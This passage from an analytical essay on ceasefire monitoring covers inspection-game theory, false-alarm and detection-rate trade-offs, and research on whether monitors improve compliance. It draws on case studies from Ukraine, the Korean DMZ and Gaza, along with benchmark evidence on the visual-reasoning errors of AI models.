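The inspector can avoid this problem by publicly committing to always check and announcing the false-alarm rate. Suppose the gain from cheating is 8 and the penalty is 4. With a strict threshold, the monitor flags 60% of cheats and 1% of innocent parties, but it would need to flag 67% of cheats to deter them. With a looser threshold, it flags 10% of innocent parties and 90% of cheats, well above the 70% it would then need. The inspector should therefore announce the looser threshold and accept the extra false alarms.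 In Avenhaus's model, the inspector should loosen the threshold only far enough to make compliance worthwhile.

Automatic sensors make such a commitment easier to believe. If a camera runs all day and the agreement sets its threshold, nobody has to decide each day whether a patrol is worth sending.

A monitor's speed matters as well as its detection rate. International safeguards aim to deter states "by the risk of early detection". *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) takes this phrase from an international treaty, and in some of its models the gain from cheating grows until the inspector discovers it. If the northern army gains 6 a year from hiding six guns and loses 4 when it is caught, it comes out ahead unless the monitor finds them within eight months on average. A monitor that was certain to find the guns, but only after a year, would have a perfect detection rate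 and still fail to deter the army.

### Forgiving a few alarms

Two armies in a ceasefire each decide every week whether to keep to it, and each can base that decision on what happened before. If they end the ceasefire at the first alarm, a false alarm will soon end it. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each week, the chance of at least one within a year is 93%.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a similar problem in economics, in which firms secretly agree to produce less to keep the price high. Each firm sees only the market price, which drops if another firm cheats by producing more, but also if customers buy less. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume cooperating.

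In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows that a low price must be due to weak demand. They still carry out the punishment, because cheating would become profitable if they didn't. In one example, the price has a 2.5% chance each week of falling low enough to trigger ten weeks of competition, which happens about once a year. Green and Porter based these numbers roughly on estimates for American railways in the 1880s. Someone reading the price records might think that the cartel kept collapsing, but it survived because these periods of competition deterred cheating.

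A ceasefire could include pauses of this kind, for example by letting both armies move some guns forward for ten days after a serious alarm. But firms in a price war lose money and can stop on schedule, while soldiers may be killed and their comrades may not want to stop. Green and Porter's firms also have to punish everyone because they can't tell who cheated. If a monitor can attribute a violation, the armies can penalise the offender alone.

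The armies could also respond only after alarms in two consecutive weeks, which would cut the chance of a mistaken response within a year from 93% to about 11%. However, they would also respond more slowly to real cheating. If the monitor flags a cheating army in 60% of the weeks in which it cheats, an army that cheats every week will provoke a response after 4.4 weeks on average, instead of 1.7. An army that cheats once and stops will usually provoke no response.

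Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people respond when a partner's refusal to cooperate may be a mistake. They had 384 people play a repeated game in pairs at Harvard. In each round, a player could pay 2 units to give the partner a larger benefit, or refuse. In the main versions, a computer reversed one choice in eight at random, and the partner could not tell whether a refusal was deliberate.

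In games with random errors where the benefit was large enough to sustain cooperation, players kept cooperating after a partner's first refusal 63% to 77% of the time, compared with 13% to 42% in games without errors. The successful strategies did not punish the first refusal, and many returned to cooperating after a punishment. With the smallest benefit, always refusing earned the most, so patience helps only when both sides gain enough from peace.

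The amount of error also mattered. With the largest benefit, players cooperated 78% of the time without errors, 82% when the computer reversed one choice in 16, and 59% when it reversed one in eight. This suggests cooperation can survive a fairly low error rate but not a much higher one. It is only loose evidence about armies, since the players earned about $22 each and faced no physical danger. The computer's errors also did real harm to the partner, so they resemble a gun crew firing without orders more than a false alarm.

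Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, discuss two additions to a strategy of returning like for like. Generosity means leaving some of the other side's offences unpunished. Contrition means accepting punishment for one's own accidental offence without retaliating. The northern army could show contrition by admitting that a crew fired without orders and accepting the loss of a gun position.

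### Equal cheating, unequal reports

A monitor can be accurate enough to deter cheating on average and still treat the two sides unequally. Suppose the northern army breaks the ceasefire with artillery, and the southern army with small drones that drop grenades. The monitor detects 90% of the artillery violations but only 40% of the drone violations. If each side commits 100 violations, the monitor reports 90 by the north and 40 by the south. The north then appears more than twice as guilty, even though nobody has lied.

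The inequality also affects deterrence. If both the gain from cheating and the penalty are 4, and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the monitor needs a detection rate of about 53%. Its average across the two armies is 65%, but its rate for the south is only 40%, so the south would gain from cheating and the north would not. The north would soon notice, and might reasonably conclude that the agreement bound only its own side.

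This is hard to correct with software. Lowering the threshold for drones would catch more of them, but it would also flag more birds and farmers' drones on the southern side, so the south would face more false accusations. Ignoring some of the artillery fire would make the reports equal but would make the monitor worse.

The monitor could instead correct the totals by dividing each count by its detection rate. For example, 90 ÷ 0.9 and 40 ÷ 0.4 both give 100. This works for yearly statistics if both armies accept the rates. It works badly for small numbers, because four reported drone attacks could easily come from as few as six real ones or as many as sixteen. The joint commission also cannot investigate attacks that the monitor estimated but did not detect.

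The better remedy is to buy sensors for the weapon that the monitor detects poorly, such as radio receivers for drones. The agreement could also set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate for each side, instead of averages across both sides.

### Why accuracy falls in the field

The simplest reason a test can mislead is that it often contains a far higher share of violations than real life. The river software, with its 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, has a precision of 99% in a test where half the recordings are of shells, but 32% on the river.

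Many tests are also too small to measure a low false-alarm rate. If the software raises no false alarms on 1,000 innocent recordings, its true rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean 60 false alarms a day. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 4,000 takes about 12,000 innocent recordings with no false alarms. Measuring the detection rate takes fewer recordings. If the software detects all 59 shells in a test, its true detection rate is probably at least 95%. The recordings also have to come from the place being monitored, because the model trained on natural disasters did so badly in Ukraine.

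An average score can hide unreliable performance too. Kelly and colleagues measured this by asking each model all four versions of a question several times. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their chance of getting all four versions right four times in a row (16 out of 16) averaged only 85.8%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

A monitor has to be right repeatedly. If a program checks photographs of 100 weapon stores every day and is right 97% of the time, it makes about three mistakes a day. If its mistakes are unrelated, it gets all 100 right less than once every two weeks. Running the program several times and taking the most common answer would help only partly, because about half of the shortfall across the 18 models came from questions that a model got wrong every time.

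About 73% of the wrong answers in the test were errors of visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. Partly hidden objects also caused frequent errors. These weaknesses matter because a ceasefire monitor has to count guns under trees and establish which side of a line they are on.

Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with other problems. More reasoning raised Google's Gemini 4 Carbon's score for consistent answers from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test with 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in the models.

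These results do not give an error rate for a ceasefire monitor. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had failed, so the test is harder for AI than everyday questions. They also tested general-purpose models, and a detector trained only to find howitzers might do better at that task. People also made mistakes on the test. A single person working without tools correctly answered the original version of each question about 91% of the time.

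The hardest problem is that armies react to the monitor. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish inspection games from factory quality control for this reason. A faulty light bulb doesn't try to pass inspection, but an army that knows the monitor detects artillery well and small drones badly can switch to drones. If it moves half its attacks to drones, the monitor's detection rate falls from 90% to 65%, even though the monitor hasn't changed. The army could also fire during thunderstorms or next to a working quarry. If it knows the monitor's threshold, it can practise staying below it.

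Deterrence depends on how often the monitor detects the violation that suits a cheat best. According to Avenhaus, models of arms control inspections show that inspectors should put more effort where cheating would be more profitable, and that cheating concentrates in the same places. A mission could look for the monitor's weak points by inviting each army to try to get harmless test shots or drones past it. The mission would need to repeat these tests every few months, because the weapons and the armies' habits would change.

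### Different standards for different consequences

No single accuracy figure is right for every alarm, because the cost of a mistake depends on what happens next.

An alarm that only prompts someone to look should miss as little as possible, and it can be wrong most of the time. The river monitor could raise an alarm whenever either sensor reports a shell. It would then catch 99.5% of shells, but only 14% of its alarms would be real. At two minutes per check, its roughly 690 alarms a day would take 23 hours to check, which three people could cover in eight-hour shifts. The number of staff and their patience limit how many false alarms are acceptable here.

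A public finding that names an army needs high precision, especially on quiet days, when each finding attracts the most attention. With one shell a day, requiring the two sensors to agree gives a precision of 18%. Suppose people then review each alarm, confirming 95% of the real ones but also 10% of the false ones. Precision rises to 67%, so one published accusation in three is still false. The monitor would need further evidence, such as a fresh crater or video of the gun, before publishing. It can take a day or two to gather this, since a late finding does less damage than a false one. It should also publish how often it has been wrong about each army.

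Before accusing anyone, a monitor can count repeated alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer security, where acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies instead. A joint commission could similarly decide to ask the army's liaison officer about a single unexplained alarm, and to visit after three such alarms from the same wood within a month.

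An automatic penalty needs a false-alarm rate too low for the river monitor to demonstrate. Suppose the armies would tolerate one mistaken penalty in ten years. At 20,000 loud events a day, that is one mistake in about 73 million events. Showing with 95% confidence that the software meets this standard would require testing it on about 219 million innocent events without a false alarm, which is 30 years of noise from the river.

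Automatic consequences make more sense where innocent events are few and people can check the facts quickly. A sealed weapons store might open by appointment twice a month, or 240 times in ten years. If the door sensor wrongly reported one in 1,000 of these openings as unauthorised, the chance of any false alarm in those ten years would be about one in five. The automatic consequence could be a joint count of the weapons within 24 hours, so a false alarm would take up an afternoon of the army's time.

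## Whether being watched makes parties comply

Calculating how accurate a monitor must be requires assuming that an army behaves better when it expects to be detected. Research comparing many ceasefires suggests that monitoring helps overall, though it shows little about how. But interviews with former monitors suggest that armies sometimes break a ceasefire because someone is watching.

### Why monitoring should help

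Fortna's three reasons (incentives, uncertainty and accidents) each depend on someone acting on what the monitor finds.

Monitors can rarely punish anyone themselves, so they usually deter violations by informing outside governments that can. If those governments do nothing, an army has little to fear from a monitor's report.

How much a party can reassure the other side depends on what monitoring it is willing to accept. A northern commander who has withdrawn all his guns from the river can say so, but a commander with six guns hidden in a wood would say the same. Letting drones fly over the wood is more convincing, because a commander with hidden guns would have much more to lose by allowing it. Monitoring can stop an accident from escalating as long as the commander is willing to wait for the monitor's answer before firing back.

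Better information calms the two armies only if the news is good. A monitor that finds the six guns has confirmed the south's suspicions.

Monitored ceasefires still tend to last longer. *The processes, practices, and consequences of international ceasefire monitoring* (Verjee, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Gothenburg, cites recent work by the political scientist Govinda Clayton in which third-party monitors were the factor most strongly correlated with how long ceasefires last. About a third of the 2,107 ceasefires reached between 1989 and 2018 formally provided for monitoring, though the monitors were not always deployed.

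### Fortna's comparison of ceasefires between states

Fortna tested her argument on ceasefires that states reached between 1946 and 1998. She used hazard analysis, which estimates the chance that a war will resume at a given time if it hasn't resumed already. This method can include ceasefires that were still holding when the study ended, whose full length was unknown.

Fortna found in a 2003 article that peace lasted longer after stronger agreements. The measures that mattered included demilitarised zones, explicit third-party guarantees, peacekeeping and joint commissions. In her 2004 book, *Peace Time*, she concluded that such agreements "markedly lessen the risk of further war".

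The result for demilitarised zones is only partly evidence about monitoring. A zone makes a monitor's work easier, because any soldier's presence inside it is a violation. But it also keeps the armies apart, which would prevent some clashes even if nobody watched.

According to *Why Peace endures* (Caplan, 2017), Fortna's separate work on UN peacekeeping found that it reduced the risk of peace breaking down by about 50% between the end of the Cold War and 1999. If the risk were 10% a year without peacekeepers and 5% with them, about 35% of settlements would survive ten years without them and 60% with them. But peacekeepers do much more than observe, so this large effect can't be attributed to observation, let alone to a camera.

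### Whether monitors go to easy or hard cases

Nobody assigns monitors to ceasefires at random. Governments may send them where peace already looks likely, which would make monitoring seem more useful than it is, or where war looks likely, which would make it seem less useful.

Suppose there are 200 ceasefires, half of them easy to keep and half hard. Without monitors, 20% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones fail. Monitors cut both rates in half, and there are enough monitors for 100 ceasefires.

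| Where the monitors go | Failures among 100 monitored ceasefires | Failures among 100 unmonitored ceasefires |
|---|---|---|
| 80 hard cases and 20 easy ones | 26 | 28 |
| 20 hard cases and 80 easy ones | 14 | 52 |

The true effect is the same in both rows, but someone who simply compared the two columns would conclude from the first row that monitors hardly matter and from the second that they prevent almost three-quarters of failures.

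Fortna deals with this by controlling for things that make peace easier or harder to keep, including how decisively one side won, how deadly the war was and how evenly matched the two sides were. In effect, she compares cases of similar difficulty. She also studies two pairs of enemies in depth: Israel and Syria, and India and Pakistan.

This is a good answer to the claim that agreements merely reflect the military situation, but a weaker one when the important difference is something researchers can't measure, such as whether both governments have privately decided to stop fighting. Such governments might accept strict monitoring and also keep the peace without it.

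Verjee accepts the correlation and notes that a 2021 study by Clayton and Sticher found the same relationship in civil wars. He mainly objects that Fortna treats monitoring as either present or absent. Such a study counts two missions as the same even if one publishes its findings every day and the other sends a private letter once a month. He also points out that non-state armed groups now play a larger role than they did in most of the wars she studied.

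### When cameras and drones should improve compliance

Sticher and Verjee (2023), in *Do Eyes in the Sky Ensure Peace on the Ground?*, worked out how remote sensing could lead to compliance. They then examined the OSCE mission in Ukraine as it operated before the full-scale invasion of 2022.

Monitoring can encourage compliance by reducing outsiders' uncertainty about what happened, so that the mission or other governments can penalize a violation, though this works only if they are willing to. Remote sensing can also help the parties signal their intentions to each other. An army that accepts drones overhead and leaves them alone gives its opponent some evidence that it means to comply. Finally, good information can keep an incident from escalating, because commanders may be more willing to deal with a violation by their own troops once the mission knows what happened.

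In Ukraine, drones and cameras let the mission observe much more, but Sticher and Verjee found that they increased compliance only minimally. According to the dissertation's summary, this was because the technology had limited legitimacy, there were practical problems with data availability, and the parties could adapt.

The result is unsurprising given how the mission worked. Other governments had the evidence but had not agreed on any penalty for violations. The parties had formally accepted the drones, then shot at them, which signalled that they did not intend peace. Daily reports were too slow for a commander who had to decide within the hour whether to fire back. Ukraine is therefore a poor test of whether remote sensing can work under good conditions, but those conditions may be rare in the wars that most need monitoring.

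More data can also distract a mission. In *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine*, Verjee warns that technology tempts monitors to follow every shot, which does little to help them identify the violations that matter. He suggests using the technology to concentrate on those violations.

### How surveillance can produce new violations

In later work, Verjee goes further and argues that remote sensing can itself lead to violence. He draws on research suggesting that surveillance tends to produce resistance, and that resisting is often a rational choice. He identifies four ways this can happen during a ceasefire.

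Remote sensing makes a new kind of violation possible. An army that wants to show defiance or keep human monitors away can attack a camera, which does the army less political damage than attacking a monitor.

The parties in Ukraine clearly attacked monitoring equipment. In 2017, small-arms fire destroyed a newly installed camera. But the motive is often unclear. Giardullo, Dorn and Stodilka (2020) cite a 2018 news report about a drone that was shot down after it spotted a Russian missile system. Whoever shot it down may only have wanted to hide the missiles, which would make the attack a by-product of another violation.

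Attacks on equipment were also a small part of the fighting. At the rate Giardullo and colleagues give, the parties attacked drones about 100 times a year, while the mission recorded more than 300,000 ceasefire violations in 2016. Even allowing for how the mission counted violations, if remote sensing caused much new violence in Ukraine, most of it must have been something other than attacks on equipment.

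Armies may break the rules to find out what the monitor can detect. Suppose the southern army on the river wants to know whether the new cameras work in fog. It can fire a mortar on a foggy morning and see whether the shot appears in the next report. The army may not want to restart the war, and may even want to know whether the north could get away with the same thing. Inviting the armies to run harmless tests might reduce the temptation, but would also help them find the monitor's blind spots.

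Remote sensing can also devalue older methods. Once the parties are used to video, they may take a patrol's written account less seriously. An army then has more reason to attack where cameras are broken or absent and only human monitors are likely to be watching. This could move violence without increasing it. For example, the southern army might fire the same number of shells, but at a village without a camera instead of one with a camera.

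Lastly, resisting the monitor can make an army better at fighting, because a crew that learns to jam the mission's drones can use the same technique on the enemy's. This effect is plausible but hard to separate from everything else an army learns during years at a front, and it would increase violence mainly if the ceasefire later failed.

Verjee also describes reasons for violations that don't depend on cameras. An army may break a ceasefire to send its opponent a message that monitors will pass on, or to draw patrols towards one place and away from another. It may also commit a small violation to learn whether anyone will punish it before it risks a larger violation.

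An interviewee in *Presence without Power* (Friedrich and Mackiewicz 2025), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, said Russia would often step up military activity before meetings of the Trilateral Contact Group, where the OSCE chaired talks with Russia and Ukraine. This is something like using violence as a message. Russia could have sent that message without any monitors, since the Ukrainians under fire would have understood it. The monitoring mission added a credible record that other governments would read.

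### What happened in Kosovo, South Sudan and Sri Lanka

Verjee looked for such effects in other missions, which relied much more on people and paper. In Kosovo, the OSCE ran a short verification mission in 1998 and 1999. In South Sudan, the regional organisation IGAD set up monitors after civil war broke out in 2013. Sri Lanka also had an international mission.

In Kosovo and South Sudan he looked mainly at reporting, the most routine part of a monitor's job. Reports can turn a vague promise into a specific one with a deadline. If the parties have agreed only that forces will withdraw, and the monitors write that a certain battalion should leave a certain town by Friday, its commander has a clear opportunity to comply, but also a clear opportunity to defy the other parties and the monitors.

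Reports also reveal what monitors do not know. If reports describe every shot around three villages but never mention a fourth, both sides can guess that the monitors cannot get there or have political reasons to avoid mentioning it. Parties used such gaps to justify their own conduct or discredit the other side. Monitors sometimes changed how they reported after a party criticised them or blocked their access.

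Verjee analysed 99 press releases by monitors in Sri Lanka and Kosovo. The monitors condemned violations and praised restraint, but they also made moral appeals, invoked international norms and chose vague wording that played down who was responsible. The press releases show how monitors tried to persuade the parties, but not whether any commander changed his mind.

The dissertation draws on unusually rich evidence. Verjee conducted more than 90 interviews about South Sudan in 2018 and 2019, including 46 with people directly involved in monitoring and others with combatants, politicians and diplomats. He later did about 50 more, mostly with monitors and support staff from Georgia, Kosovo and Ukraine. He also read 173 files from the Kosovo mission, on condition that he not quote the restricted ones.

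He also advised the mediators in South Sudan and helped set up the office overseeing the 2015 peace agreement, until the government expelled him a few months before the agreement collapsed in 2016. He argues that poor monitoring contributed to the collapse. His experience gave him access few researchers have, but also strong prior views, which he acknowledges.

Interviews like these can reveal mechanisms that a large dataset would miss, but they are less good at establishing motives when the people interviewed are not the ones who fired. The study of surveillance in Ukraine is based on 52 interviews and written exchanges with former monitors, who could describe a drone being shot down but usually had to infer why. Verjee's method starts with known violations and looks for ways monitoring could have led to them, so it cannot show how many there would have been without monitors.

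He does not claim that his cases are representative or that monitoring makes ceasefires shorter on average, and he leaves it to future research to establish how common these violations are. His findings are therefore compatible with Fortna's. For example, a mission that prevented 100 violations and provoked ten would be consistent with both, and it would have good reason to find out which of its practices had provoked the ten.

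### Whether the OSCE mission reduced the violence

The mission in Ukraine documented more than 1.5 million ceasefire violations between 2016 and 2021, according to Friedrich and Mackiewicz. They argue that it fulfilled its task of recording violations but was never set up to deter them, and that it "inadvertently stabilized a violent status quo". The Minsk agreements defined neither the line of contact nor a violation. The mission did not say which side had committed a violation, and no penalty followed. If there is no penalty, an army can still gain from cheating even when 99% of violations are detected.

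Verjee reached a similar view in 2022, blaming conflicting interpretations of the mandate, the inability to assign responsibility and the failure to act on violations. Kemp likewise thinks technology can credibly strengthen compliance only if there is a mechanism for following up violations.

The records may even have done some harm. Monitors had much better access to areas under Ukrainian control, so they paid those areas too much attention. Friedrich and Mackiewicz, who interviewed nine former staff members and officials, report that Russia repeatedly raised individual violations, even in calls between heads of state. Doing so helped Russia accuse Ukraine of breaking the agreements and kept the talks away from the political issues.

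They want any future mission to have automatic economic sanctions or a strong military force behind it. But a punitive approach may lead the parties to stop cooperating. Buchanan and colleagues argue that monitoring is better at building confidence and communication than at policing, and that punishment can make parties defensive and less committed. Naming culprits would probably have made the mission's work harder, especially where it needed armed groups' permission to move around. However, building confidence requires both sides to want it. Friedrich and Mackiewicz make a strong case that Russia wanted control over Ukraine's affairs, and better communication between local commanders would not have changed that.

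A more favourable view is that the mission limited local fighting although it could not end the war. It had a mandate to facilitate dialogue as well as to observe, and it stayed in place for eight years. Recorded violations also fell sharply. They totalled about 1.33 million from 2016 to 2019, so if the total for all six years was between 1.5 and 1.6 million, they averaged at most about 135,000 a year in 2020 and 2021, less than half the 2019 figure.

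The timing gives little reason to credit the mission for this. It had been there since 2014 and had flown drones for most of that time, so something else must have changed by 2020. The mission may still have helped the parties keep the violence down once they had decided to.

Recorded violations rose by 27% in 2017, when long-range drone flights were interrupted, and fell by 22% in 2018, when the flights resumed. This is weak evidence that the drones deterred violations. The mission was still using small drones, cameras and patrols during the interruption, the intensity of the war varied for many other reasons, and the count also depended on how many cameras the mission had.

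A better test would compare stretches of the front before and after a camera arrived, using a separate instrument to count explosions. Seismometers could do this for larger shells, because their ability to detect explosions doesn't depend on whether a camera is nearby. Without such a comparison, the claim that the mission reduced local fighting is plausible but unproven. The claim that it failed to deter is better supported, though the 2022 invasion is not a fair measure of that failure, because unarmed monitors could not have stopped an invasion.

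### Whether AI makes a difference

No study seems to isolate the effect of AI analysis on compliance. Fortna compared agreements with different provisions, and Sticher and Verjee examined drones, cameras and satellites. People seem to have searched that mission's footage themselves, so its record cannot show what automated analysis would have changed.

AI could plausibly help most with accidents, where speed matters. If software found the relevant minute of video soon after a shell landed, the monitor could call both commanders before either fired back. AI would do less to deter violations in a place like Ukraine, where the mission already had far more evidence of them than anyone was prepared to act on. Armies would also have a new system whose limits they could test.

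A mission could measure the effect of automated alerts by installing the same cameras at, say, 40 trouble spots and choosing 20 at random to receive the alerts. Staff would review footage from the other 20 in the usual way. Both groups would need the same rules for reporting and follow-up, and independent sensors would have to count the explosions. Otherwise, the sites with alerts might appear more violent only because the software had detected more of the violence.

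## Who runs the monitor and who judges violations

Whoever runs a sensor sees its alarms first and can withhold them. Two armies could therefore agree on the cameras, the software and the alarm threshold, and still reject a monitor because of who would operate it.

Attributing a violation takes a decision as well as evidence. Someone has to define a violation, and someone has to see the raw recordings. The accused party needs a way to contest the finding, and someone has to decide whether to publish it. Suppose a camera on the river films a northern lorry towing a long object under a tarpaulin inside a zone where guns are banned. The south may never hear of the lorry if the northern army runs the camera, and the north cannot check the accusation if the southern army runs it. In both cases, someone still has to decide whether a gun leaving the zone two days late counts as a violation.

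### South Korea's cameras in the Demilitarised Zone

The Korean Demilitarised Zone (DMZ), 240 km long and 4 km wide, has separated North and South Korea since the armistice of 1953. South Korea's military watches it with thousands of cameras and has started using AI recognition software with them, according to *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems* (Bosack, 2026). Bosack was deputy secretary of the United Nations Command's armistice commission, where he worked on enforcing the armistice and negotiated with the North Korean army.

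South Korea is automating the guarding of the Demilitarized Zone partly because it is short of soldiers. Its low birth rate has helped cut the armed forces to about 450,000. Patrols are also dangerous because the zone contains an estimated two million mines and unexploded shells. The government plans three phases. In the first, drones, ground robots and remote-controlled guns join the soldiers in the zone. The military has already introduced remote-controlled grenade launchers and heavy machine guns there and is considering armed drones. In the second phase, fewer soldiers stay in the zone, and operators control the machines from a hub in the rear. In the third, the machines run on their own, and people step in only after an incident or a fault.

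The software will have to interpret some ambiguous scenes. North Korean soldiers sometimes do manual work in the DMZ, and on thermal images an axe can look like a rifle. Defectors also cross from time to time. If the cameras recorded soldiers carrying tools 1,000 times a month and the software mistook 2% of the tools for guns, it would produce 20 false reports of armed soldiers a month. Each could lead a neutral monitor to make a false accusation. In Korea, the army that receives the alarms also has machine guns in the zone, so a false alarm could lead to shooting.

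South Korea has not discussed using drones to monitor the DMZ with the North. The two governments last negotiated about drones in 2018, when they agreed to keep them at least 10 km from the dividing line in the west and 15 km in the east. South Korea's plans conflicted with that agreement, which both sides have since abandoned. The 1953 armistice remains, but it has no provisions on uncrewed systems. South Korea could argue that monitoring drones are allowed because the armistice does not forbid them, while North Korea could argue that every one is a violation because the armistice does not allow them.

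North and South Korea also each have reason to doubt that the other's drones are only monitoring. Bosack lists northern drone flights into the South in 2014, 2017 and 2022, and southern flights into the North in response to the 2022 incursion. The United Nations Command said both Koreas had violated the armistice in the 2022 exchange. In October 2024 South Korea sent drones to drop leaflets on Pyongyang, and in January 2026 the North accused the South of at least two more flights.

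Bosack groups the problems into five dilemmas. The legal dilemma is the gap in the armistice. The moral one is that software may misjudge what people are doing, or use force without a human decision. The technological one is that armies design their systems for combat, while commercial systems are not made for places like the DMZ. The practical one covers breakdowns, such as a drone that loses its radio link and drifts over the line, or a gun that keeps firing after the operator releases the trigger. The known failure in Korea was a remote-controlled gun that failed to fire during an exchange of fire in May 2020. The security dilemma is that North Korea may respond to the South's machines with more of its own, which would leave both sides less safe.

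Bosack gives no error rates, so it is hard to know how serious the moral and practical dilemmas are. The legal and security dilemmas would remain even if the software never made a mistake. He recommends that the parties list the permitted systems in their agreement before anyone installs them, and that people keep direct control of anything mobile or armed. He would let fixed cameras run automatically. That seems sensible, because an operator who receives a mistaken report of a rifle can look at the picture before anyone reacts.

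South Korea can use cameras to warn itself of an attack whether or not the North trusts them. But it couldn't expect the North to accept a claimed violation that only South Korean officers and software had detected.

### A US-led monitor for Ukraine

An outside power can be a more acceptable monitor than the enemy, depending on its relations with each side. The Paris Declaration came out of a meeting in Paris on 6 January 2026 between representatives of more than 30 countries that support Ukraine, known as the Coalition of the Willing. It provides for a US-led mechanism to monitor and verify a ceasefire. Russia does not belong to the coalition, whose representatives would form a special commission to review any breaches, according to *The Paris Declaration*, an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW.

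The coalition assigned the leading role to the United States. American envoys attended the meeting, but the United States did not sign the declaration, so it had not formally accepted the role.

A good argument for keeping Russia off the commission is that the commission could then keep working even if Russia disputed its findings. A single Russian objection was enough to close the OSCE mission.

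But the declaration also commits the coalition to continued military support for Ukraine, and Britain and France plan to station troops there. Even if the commission judged fairly, Russia could dismiss its findings as those of Ukraine's allies, and would have little reason to allow sensors on its side of the line. Having cameras only on the Ukrainian side could also work against Ukraine, because they would record Ukrainian violations in more detail than Russian ones. The OSCE likewise had better access to areas under Ukrainian control.

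The mechanism still has no ceasefire to monitor. Fenbert (2026) reports in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* that US-brokered talks between Russia and Ukraine in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026 ended without a breakthrough, but with a promise to continue and to invite European governments. European, Ukrainian and American officials met online on 4 December to prepare, and that day Britain and France accused Russia of "blatant stalling tactics".

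Ukraine's European allies have since settled on a format for peace talks with Russia that includes a separate working group on ceasefire monitoring, according to a Politico article cited in *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism* (Nowakowsky, 2026). Russia could help to design the monitor through these talks, but that wouldn't guarantee it a place on the body that judges violations. By 7 December, Russia had not agreed to the format and nobody had set a date for the next round.

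The European Union is developing a "snapback" mechanism that would lift sanctions gradually if Russia complied with a peace agreement and restore them at once if Russia broke it. This could provide the penalty that was missing when the OSCE was in Ukraine. But someone would have to decide whether Russia had broken the agreement. If the EU decided, it would be both judge and enforcer. If it relied on a monitoring commission, the commission's findings could restore sanctions, so Russia would have more reason to contest them and Ukraine would have more to gain from a false finding against Russia. Snapback would therefore work better for a clear violation, such as the seizure of a town, than for a disputed one, such as the firing of a mortar round.

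### The coordination centre for Gaza

The United States already leads a monitoring effort in Gaza. After the ceasefire between Israel and Hamas took effect on 10 October 2025, about 200 American military personnel began working at the Civil-Military Coordination Center in Kiryat Gat, in southern Israel. Israelis and officials from several other countries work there too.

At least two American technology companies had a presence there in the first weeks. *In new peace, US firms will help Israel spy*, a critical article that Responsible Statecraft reprinted from +972 Magazine, cites a seating chart with a place for a representative of Maven, Palantir's military data system. A US Army photograph from 12 November 2025 shows American and German personnel at the centre in front of a screen running Palantir software. Presentations there also named Dataminr, whose software searches social media for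 signs of events as they happen.

Maven is a program that lets commanders search satellite images, drone video, intercepted communications and other data in one place. The United States has used it to guide air strikes in Yemen, Syria and Iraq. A monitor could use the same functions to find everything sensors had recorded near a reported explosion. The seating chart and the photograph show that the software was there, but not whether anyone used it to look for ceasefire violations or which drones supplied it with video.

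It is also uncertain who saw the output. Responsible Statecraft argues that the data would probably reach Israel, because the United States shared drone footage, satellite images and intercepts with it during the war. This inference is reasonable, since Israeli officers work at the centre. An Israeli major general still led the centre's Israeli side when American troops rotated there on 24 November 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il (2026), a Russian-language Israeli news site. There is no sign that Hamas has similar access.

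American officers at the centre watched Israeli troops in real time, but Gaza's health ministry reported that Israeli soldiers had killed more than 340 Palestinians in roughly the first six weeks. The International Crisis Group's *Hollow Promises* (2026) reports that Israeli attacks during the ceasefire had killed more than 1,200 people by late August 2026. Observation alone did not stop the killing, though these figures don't show how many people would have died without the American observers.

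A plan for a separate body to judge violations followed on 30 July 2026, in a roadmap that Hamas accepted. The Associated Press published the text, which ABC News carried as *Read the full text of the deal for Hamas to disarm* (2026). The Board of Peace, an international body chaired by President Trump, was to set up an International Verification Committee with representatives of the Board, the ceasefire's guarantors and a planned International Stabilization Force. The committee would observe violations and certify that both sides had completed each phase before the next began. Neither Israel nor Hamas would have a seat.

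The parties immediately disagreed about the order of the steps. Axios' *Trump touts "historic" agreement to disarm Hamas, rebuild Gaza* (2026) reported that a Hamas official said the group would take no steps towards disarmament before Israel withdrew. Israel insisted that Hamas give up all its weapons and tunnels first. On 3 August, after meeting Prime Minister Netanyahu, the Board contradicted its own roadmap and said that total disarmament had to come first. Netanyahu rejected the roadmap six days later.

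A verification committee cannot resolve a change like that, because even a perfect count of rifles would not show which version applied. The July text let Hamas keep its weapons until Israel had met its remaining first-phase commitments, but under the Board's August statement, Hamas would be holding up the plan by keeping them.

The Board's envoy for Gaza, Nickolay Mladenov, announced in August that a new mechanism for monitoring violations had begun work and promised that "every verified violation will be addressed". The Yeshiva World's *GAZA MONITORING*, which quoted him on 12 August, also reported that senior Board officials believed Israel was largely keeping to the ceasefire and holding its forces on the Yellow Line, the agreed boundary between Israeli and Hamas control. On 24 August, *Hollow Promises* said that Israeli troops were pushing beyond that line. By 26 August, Board officials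 had accused both sides of violations, according to ynet Global's *Trump’s top Gaza official warns Israeli strikes could derail ceasefire* (2026).

Israel also influences who works at the centre, because the centre is on its territory. In late August it considered expelling the British officials from the centre, by then renamed the International Gaza Support Center, "in light of Britain's conduct in recent months", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel may expel UK and European officials from postwar Gaza center*. Britain had the second-largest delegation after the United States, and the American commander's deputy was British. According to Eichner (2026), writing in Hebrew for the Israeli news site ynet, the British government responded that removing its staff would harm the peace effort. A monitor whose staff can be removed over their government's foreign policy will find it harder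 to criticise the host.

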